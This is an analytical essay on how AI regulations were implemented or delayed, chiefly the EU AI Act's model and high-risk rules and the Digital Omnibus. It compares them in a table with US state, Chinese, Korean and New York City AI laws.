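The politics around the AI Act changed just a month after it came into force. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on the EU's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He blamed part of Europe's weakness in technology on heavy and overlapping rules, including the AI Act. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU understood their drawbacks better. But he also said that the prohibitions had caused no major complications and that the code of practice had clarified what model developers had to do.

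The Digital Omnibus came out of this change of mood. Vera Lúcia Raposo wrote in Verfassungsblog that its language of "simplification" and "burden reduction" seemed to follow Draghi, although she found its changes more cosmetic than real.

Companies did not get everything they lobbied for. The European executives who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted a two-year pause that included the duties on AI models. The Commission let those duties begin the next month, and the delays it proposed in November did not affect them. American model developers are among the richest companies in the world and had a sympathetic government in Washington. If money and pressure had decided which rules lasted, the model duties should have been at least as vulnerable as the rules the Commission proposed to delay.

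The EU had already postponed a slowly written law 18 months before Draghi's report. It adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017, after nearly five years of negotiation. In March 2023, it extended the deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, mainly because there were too few notified bodies to assess them. The AI Act also faces a shortage of assessors.

Lobbying and competitiveness better explain the parts of the Omnibus unrelated to missing standards. The delay in standards did not require legislators to weaken the duty on staff literacy, shorten the entries in the register or move machinery out of the Act's direct reach. Legislators also postponed high-risk duties that never depended on standards. For example, some organisations must assess a high-risk AI system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, and they need a form from the AI Office to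 do so. The Commission published a draft of the form only in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January, according to Uuk. Under the original timetable, the duty would have started in August, before there was a draft.

Missing documents probably gave the legislators a good reason to delay, and concern about competitiveness made them willing to use it and ask for more. Nobody can show what the Omnibus would have looked like without Draghi, but the July letter got much less than it asked for.

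### Who has to finish the rule

Legislators can write a duty that a company can follow as soon as the law takes effect, leave the detail to one public body, or make the rule depend on several organisations they do not control. The table sorts some of the main rules by how much work remained after adoption.

| Rule | Fast or slow | Who had to finish it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Fast | Nobody | On time |
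| Utah, disclosure duties | Fast | Nobody | On time |
| EU, prohibited practices | Slow | Nobody | On time |
| California, SB 53 | Slow | Nobody | On time |
| California, SB 942 | Slow | Nobody | Seven months late |
| China, Interim Measures | Fast | One agency | On time |
| EU, general-purpose models | Fast | The Commission and its AI Office | On time |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Slow | One ministry | On time, without fines |
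| New York City, Local Law 144 | Slow | One city department | Six months late |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Fast | Attorney general, if he chose to write rules | Never |
| EU, high-risk systems | Slow | Two standards bodies, 27 governments, outside assessors | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |

Four of the five rules that didn't depend on another organisation started on time, two of them written quickly and two slowly. California chose to delay the fifth, SB 942, to match the EU's date. Rules with one public body in charge have a more mixed record, and the only AI rule that depended on many outside organisations had the longest delay. One case proves little, but the medical device law had the same trouble with assessors.

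A law that takes effect early does not necessarily last. California's law against election deepfakes needed no further rules, but a judge suspended it within weeks. Fixed duties also age badly when they contain a number, as the EU's 10^25 threshold shows, and do better without one. Utah's principle that a business cannot blame its AI and Tennessee's definition of a voice have hardly dated because neither depends on how the technology works.

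Leaving the detail to a public body makes a rule easier to update, but it also lets that body narrow the rule. South Korea's ministry did so in its decree, New York City's department in its definition of a hiring tool, and California's privacy agency in its rules on automated decisions. In each case, the text the public had fought over stayed in place, and the agency made the change in a document that fewer people read. The EU's code of practice partly avoided this because its drafts drew wide comment, including a protest from legislators.

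A rule's design does not fully explain whether it lasts, as Colorado's 2024 act shows. Companies could have followed much of the act without waiting for the attorney general, but it still failed because the act's central duty lost support in the legislature.

### What the AI Act's two halves have in common

The AI Act is the nearest thing to an experiment. The same legislators adopted its model chapter and its high-risk rules in a single vote, and both then faced the same new Parliament, new Commission, Draghi report and Omnibus. National differences and changes of government therefore cannot explain why the EU left the model duties alone and postponed the high-risk ones.

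Other differences could also explain which rules lasted. The model chapter covers a few dozen companies, most of them foreign, while the high-risk rules cover a much larger and more varied group, including European manufacturers whose governments want to protect them. Some of the model duties, such as keeping documents and reporting incidents, are also simpler than proving that a medical device's AI is accurate enough. And the model duties were already in force when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so a delay would have interrupted rules that companies were following. Being in force offered only limited protection, though, because the EU weakened the literacy duty after it had taken effect.

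The two halves also differed in both drafting speed and design, so comparing them alone cannot show which mattered. The prohibitions took just as long to write but started on time, which suggests that design mattered, although a ban on a few practices also affects far fewer companies than rules for hiring software and medical devices.

The next high-risk deadline, in December 2027, could provide a better test. If the standards are late again, the Act lets the Commission write its own common specifications, and companies that follow them would be presumed to comply, just as if they had followed the standards. A single public body would then finish the work, much as the AI Office did with the code of practice, while the companies, the duties and the years of preparation behind them would be the same as before.
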